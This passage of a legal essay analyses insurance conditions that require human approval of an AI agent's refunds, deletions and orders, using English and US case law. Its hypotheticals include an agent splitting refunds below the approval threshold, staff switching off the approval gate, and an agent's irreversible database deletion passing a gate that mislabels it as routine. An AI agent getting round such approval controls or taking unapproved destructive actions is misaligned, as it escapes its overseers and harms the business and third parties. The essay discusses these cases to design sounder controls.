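A duty to take "reasonable precautions" would be a weak substitute for the specimen's details, because English courts give such duties little force. *Fraser v B N Furman (Productions) Ltd* (1967) concerned an employer's liability policy that made reasonable precautions a condition precedent. The court held that the employer did not have to avert dangers it had not foreseen. Fenchurch Law's *Reasonable precautions conditions* explains that a stricter reading would remove cover for the negligence that the policyholder wanted to insure. The insurer must therefore show that the policyholder was reckless, and the Financial Ombudsman Service applied the same test in *DRN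 6053686*.

Browne Jacobson's *Take care but how much* describes an Australian policyholder who failed a duty of this kind. The policyholder recognised the danger from nearby power lines but did not care about preventing it, so the insurer could refuse the claim. Similarly, a retailer might lose its cover if its managers knew that the agent could bypass the gate and did nothing, but would probably keep it if they honestly believed that a faulty gate worked.

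Specific promises are stricter. The breach in *Scotbeef* was not reckless, HFW notes, but the insurer still won.

### When an insurer gives up its rights

An insurer can waive a breach, giving up its right to rely on it. In *Kosmar Villa Holidays Plc v Trustees of Syndicate 1243* (2008), a tour operator's client dived into a swimming pool and fractured his spine. The operator broke a condition precedent that required it to notify its insurers immediately. According to Pinsent Masons, the insurers then corresponded about the claim without reserving their rights, but the Court of Appeal held that they had not waived the breach. Lord Justice Rix said that choosing to give up a right generally requires knowledge of all the relevant facts. *Insurance: waiver of breach of condition precedent*, by CMS, nonetheless advises insurers to reserve their rights as soon as they suspect a breach.

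Suppose the retailer emails its insurer in March to report that the gate misses bank transfers, and gets no reply. After *Kosmar*, that silence would probably not be a waiver. The retailer would have a better argument if the insurer had known about the gap and told it to carry on.

The retailer might also argue estoppel, which can stop one side from going back on a position that the other relied on. In the petrol-cargo case, *MOK v Argo* (2024), the High Court judge would have rejected this argument because the oil trader had no evidence that it would have acted differently. The retailer should therefore keep evidence of its reliance, such as an email cancelling a repair to the gate because the insurer had said it could wait.

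American states differ on whether a policyholder can rely on waiver at all. A decision from the New York Courts repeats the rule that waiver is "simply inapplicable" to whether cover exists, including under an exclusion. The Commercial Division Blog (2017) reports that a New York appeal court also rejected waiver when a group of apartment buildings had breached a policy condition to keep its sprinklers working.

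Wiley Rein's *Texas Supreme Court Holds that Waiver and Estoppel Cannot Be Used To Expand Coverage* (2008) reports that an insurer was not bound by its agreement to pay some legal costs, because the policy did not cover them. The firm had filed a brief supporting the insurer. But Chriss writes in *Insurance Law Update* (2018) that insurers can waive conditions and often do. A Texas retailer might therefore have a better waiver argument if its policy made approval a condition than if it excluded unapproved actions.

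### Refunds split to stay under the threshold

A fraudster asks for $48,000, and the agent sends six refunds of $8,000 to the same account in one afternoon. Nobody approves any of them, and the retailer claims $38,000 after the deductible.

The retailer would probably win in England, because none of the six refunds was above $10,000. The insurer could reasonably argue that the six were one refund, but English courts expect an insurer to spell out an obligation if the policyholder would lose its cover by breaking it. In an American state with the strict rule, the retailer's position would be stronger. Even if the court found the wording ambiguous, the insurer could not use the negotiations to show that both sides meant to count split payments together.

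The result could change if the agent's instructions and log showed that a manager had told it to split large refunds, because a court would then have much less sympathy for the retailer.

The insurer could add to paragraph 1: "Payments within 30 days to the same person or account, or for the same order, count as one payment." The first refund of $8,000 would still need no approval. The second would bring the total to $16,000, so it and the next four would need approval. The insurer would then owe nothing, since the first refund is smaller than the deductible.

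### An approval given in two seconds

The gate shows a manager a $60,000 refund request alongside the original order, for which the customer paid $600. The manager clicks "approve" two seconds later.

The retailer would probably win this claim too. Paragraph 3 requires the gate to show the order, but nothing in the clause requires the manager to read it. In *MOK*, the policy did not describe how to carry out an "inspection" of the pipelines. The judge was inclined to think that the surveyor had to take only the steps usual in the industry. Testing samples might have been best practice, but nobody had shown that it was customary.

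By analogy, "approve" would mean whatever managers usually do before approving a refund. The insurer might win if it proved that retailers normally compare each refund with the order, but that could be hard to prove because people approve software prompts so readily.

The law firm Anderson Kill quotes a Florida Supreme Court decision that an insurer cannot insist on a narrow reading of the cover if it leaves a term undefined. That would help a Florida retailer. But the trial court in the Star Title case disregarded an employee's approval where the company had promised a phone check, although the appeal court did not decide that point.

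The most useful evidence would be how long the manager took to click after the request appeared, what else they approved that day, and how they did on planted fraudulent requests.

A duty to review each request "with reasonable care" would probably help the insurer only if the manager had been reckless. It would be better to require an act that leaves a record, such as typing in the original purchase price before the "approve" button works. A manager who has just typed "$600" is more likely to question a $60,000 refund. A minimum viewing time of 30 seconds would be simpler, but the manager could spend it looking at something else.

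### The manager would have agreed

An employee switches off the approval gate, and the agent refunds $60,000 to a fraudster who sent a forged receipt. The finance manager testifies that they would have approved the refund because the forgery was convincing.

In England, the insurer would probably win this dispute. Under section 11 of the 2015 Act, the retailer would have to show that the missing approval *could not* have increased the risk, but a manager who would probably have approved the refund might still have noticed something wrong. The judge's non-binding comments in *MOK* also favour the insurer.

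The retailer would have a better chance in an American state where the test is whether the breach contributed to the loss. Texas has such a test, but it does not apply to losses like this one. New York's increased-risk test would probably favour the insurer.

The manager's past decisions would be better evidence than testimony given after the loss. If the manager had caught 3 of 20 planted forgeries of similar quality, a review would have had some chance of stopping this one. Catching none might not prove that a review could not have helped, but it would be the retailer's best evidence.

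The clause could accept a late approval if the gate failed by accident, the manager reviewed the required information within 24 hours, and nobody yet knew of a loss. This would replace a guess about what the manager would have done with a record of what they did. The exception should not cover a gate that someone switched off deliberately, because otherwise staff could issue refunds first and ask for approval later.

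### A missed approval unconnected with the loss

On Monday the agent issues a $50,000 refund to a genuine customer without approval. On Tuesday it emails the customer list to the wrong supplier, and the retailer has to pay customers $60,000 in compensation.

The retailer should win easily. Paragraph 7 lets the insurer refuse only a loss that arises from the unapproved action, and the leak came from a different action. Section 11 of the *Insurance Act 2015* would probably lead to the same result without paragraph 7. In a similar example in the Act's explanatory notes, a missing window lock does not defeat a flood claim.

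The insurer could avoid section 11 only by arguing that the clause defines "the risk as a whole." According to Mondaq's *Singapore High Court considers section 11 of the Insurance Act 2015*, the judge thought only fundamental and extensive terms do this, such as limits on where or how the policyholder may use the insured property, though her view was not necessary to the decision. A rule about three kinds of agent action seems much narrower than those terms.

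New York's rule would probably lead to the same result, but in a state with no causal-connection rule, the retailer would depend on paragraph 7. The agent's log should show that the refund and the email were separate tasks.

Suppose the loss comes from Monday's refund itself. The retailer gave the payment company the correct account details, but the company sent the $50,000 to a stranger. The retailer would argue that no manager could have prevented that error. The insurer could reply, following *MOK*, that checking recipients reduces the risk of money going to the wrong person.

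A court could decide this version of the claim for either side. HSF Kramer points out that the judge's approach may be hard to reconcile with the purpose of section 11. The parties could avoid the dispute by adding that paragraph 7 does not apply to an error that a bank or payment company makes after receiving a correct instruction.

### A deletion that the software labelled routine

The agent sends a command through a tool that accepts any database instruction. The gate labels the command a "routine query" and lets it through, but it permanently deletes the retailer's order history, which costs $90,000 to rebuild.

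The insurer would probably win in England. Paragraph 1 depends on the action's actual effect, and nobody approved this deletion. Neither the retailer's honest belief in the label nor an argument that the gate could not have recognised the command would help. The judge in *MOK* said it was well established that impossibility of compliance is no defence to a breach of warranty. She read "clean" practically, since no pipeline is ever completely free of residue, but "a deletion that the policyholder cannot reverse" leaves less room for interpretation.

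Some American courts give weight to what a policyholder reasonably expected its policy to cover. In those courts, the retailer could argue that it had bought a reputable gate and expected the policy to cover a hidden fault. Its case would be stronger if the insurer had approved that gate before the policy began.

The adjuster would need the exact command, copies of the database from before and after it ran, and the gate's version and settings. The adjuster should also check the backups, because paragraph 1 does not apply to a deletion that the retailer can reverse.

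This outcome seems harsh if the retailer could not have known about the fault. The clause could preserve cover for a mislabelled action as long as the retailer had:

- tested the gate with deletion commands in the past three months
- used a gate that reads the command itself as well as the tool's label
- fixed or reported every fault it knew about

These steps are more useful to the insurer than "reasonable precautions," because it can check each one without proving recklessness. They also give the retailer a way to keep its cover even if the gate is imperfect.

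### Waiting for an absent approver

On a Friday the agent proposes a $30,000 stock order for a holiday weekend. The finance manager is ill and the deputy is on a flight. After eight hours the agent saves a draft, as paragraph 6 requires. The supplier sells out, and the retailer loses $60,000 in profit.

The retailer has kept every promise, so paragraph 7 gives the insurer no defence. The retailer must still show that the policy covers this kind of loss. If the policy covers only losses from the agent's "actions," the insurer would probably win in England, because waiting for an answer is not an action in any ordinary sense. If it covers "acts or failures to act" and includes lost profits, the retailer should win.

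A court in a state that protects policyholders' reasonable expectations might be more sympathetic to a retailer that lost money by obeying its insurer's condition. Waiver would help the retailer less, because the New York and Texas decisions suggest that even if the insurer had paid a similar claim the year before, this would not create cover that the policy lacked.

The gate's log would show who it sent approval requests to and when. The retailer would also need the supplier's stock records and its own past sales figures to prove that the delay caused the loss and how large the loss was.

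The policy could cover losses caused by waiting for approval, up to, say, $50,000. Without some cover, a clerk who sees stock running out has a reason to bypass the approval gate, and the retailer would then be uninsured if the order turned out to be fraudulent. The clause could also let the finance manager approve limits in advance for urgent orders from named suppliers. This would have saved the Friday order, but the manager would have made the decision with less information than was available on the day.

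### Refusing the claim or raising the deductible

Under paragraph 7, the retailer loses its whole claim if an approval is missing. The insurer could instead keep the $10,000 deductible for approved actions and raise it to $100,000 for unapproved ones.

| Loss | Insurer pays if approved | If not approved, under paragraph 7 | If not approved, with the $100,000 deductible |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $50,000 | $0 | $0 |
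| $250,000 | $240,000 | $0 | $150,000 |

For losses up to $100,000, a missing approval costs the retailer the same under both designs. Above that, the cost is $90,000 under the higher deductible but keeps rising with the loss under paragraph 7.

Section 11 would probably also apply to the higher deductible. As set out in *Warranties and other terms*, it prevents an insurer from using an irrelevant breach to "exclude, limit or discharge" its liability. Paying $150,000 instead of $240,000 seems to limit that liability, although this too is an inference from the wording.

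Both designs give the retailer a strong reason to obtain an approval but much less reason to make sure the manager checks carefully. Suppose a $250,000 refund has a 1% chance of being fraudulent, and a manager who checks it properly would stop 60% of such frauds. The table shows the average loss the retailer itself would bear.

| What the retailer does | Under paragraph 7 | With the $100,000 deductible |
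|---|---|---|
| Issues the refund without approval | $2,500 | $1,000 |
| Approves it without reading | $100 | $100 |
| Checks it properly | $40 | $40 |

Under paragraph 7, the retailer saves $2,400 on average just by having someone click "approve." Reading the request saves it only another $60, though a proper check prevents an average loss of $1,500. The higher deductible cuts the saving from clicking to $900 but leaves the saving from reading at $60. If the insurer wants careful reviews, it needs another incentive, such as a discount when managers do well on planted requests.

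The higher deductible encourages honest reporting more than paragraph 7 does. A retailer that discovers a missing approval after a $250,000 loss would give up $240,000 by admitting it under paragraph 7, but $90,000 under the higher deductible. Both amounts are large enough to tempt someone to backdate a record, so the insurer would still want a copy of the log that the retailer cannot edit. To give staff a reason to report faults early, the insurer could also lower the $100,000 deductible to $50,000 if the retailer reports a fault in the gate within two days of finding it and before any loss.

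The choice matters most to outsiders the agent harms. Suppose an unapproved deletion leaves the retailer owing its customers $250,000, and the retailer goes bankrupt. Under paragraph 7, the customers would get nothing from the insurer, as Scotbeef got nothing for its spoiled meat. With the higher deductible, the insurer would owe $150,000, and the customers would probably lose much of the rest. To protect them better, the insurer could also pay the first $100,000 and then try to recover that sum from the retailer, but the insurer would charge for the risk that the retailer could not repay.

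Insurance for English solicitors shows how a profession can protect its clients. In *Impact Funding*, the UK Supreme Court explained that solicitors had to buy insurance on minimum terms, which allowed insurers only a short list of exclusions. It quoted an earlier judgment that the power to require this insurance was mainly meant to protect the public, not the solicitors. But the court still applied one of the permitted exclusions against a lender, which was not a client.

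Similarly, the American restatement accepts that compensating injured people is one purpose of liability insurance, but not that courts should strain a policy's words to achieve it. A government that wanted to protect people harmed by AI agents would therefore do better to require minimum terms, including one that prevents insurers from refusing to compensate victims because an approval was missing.
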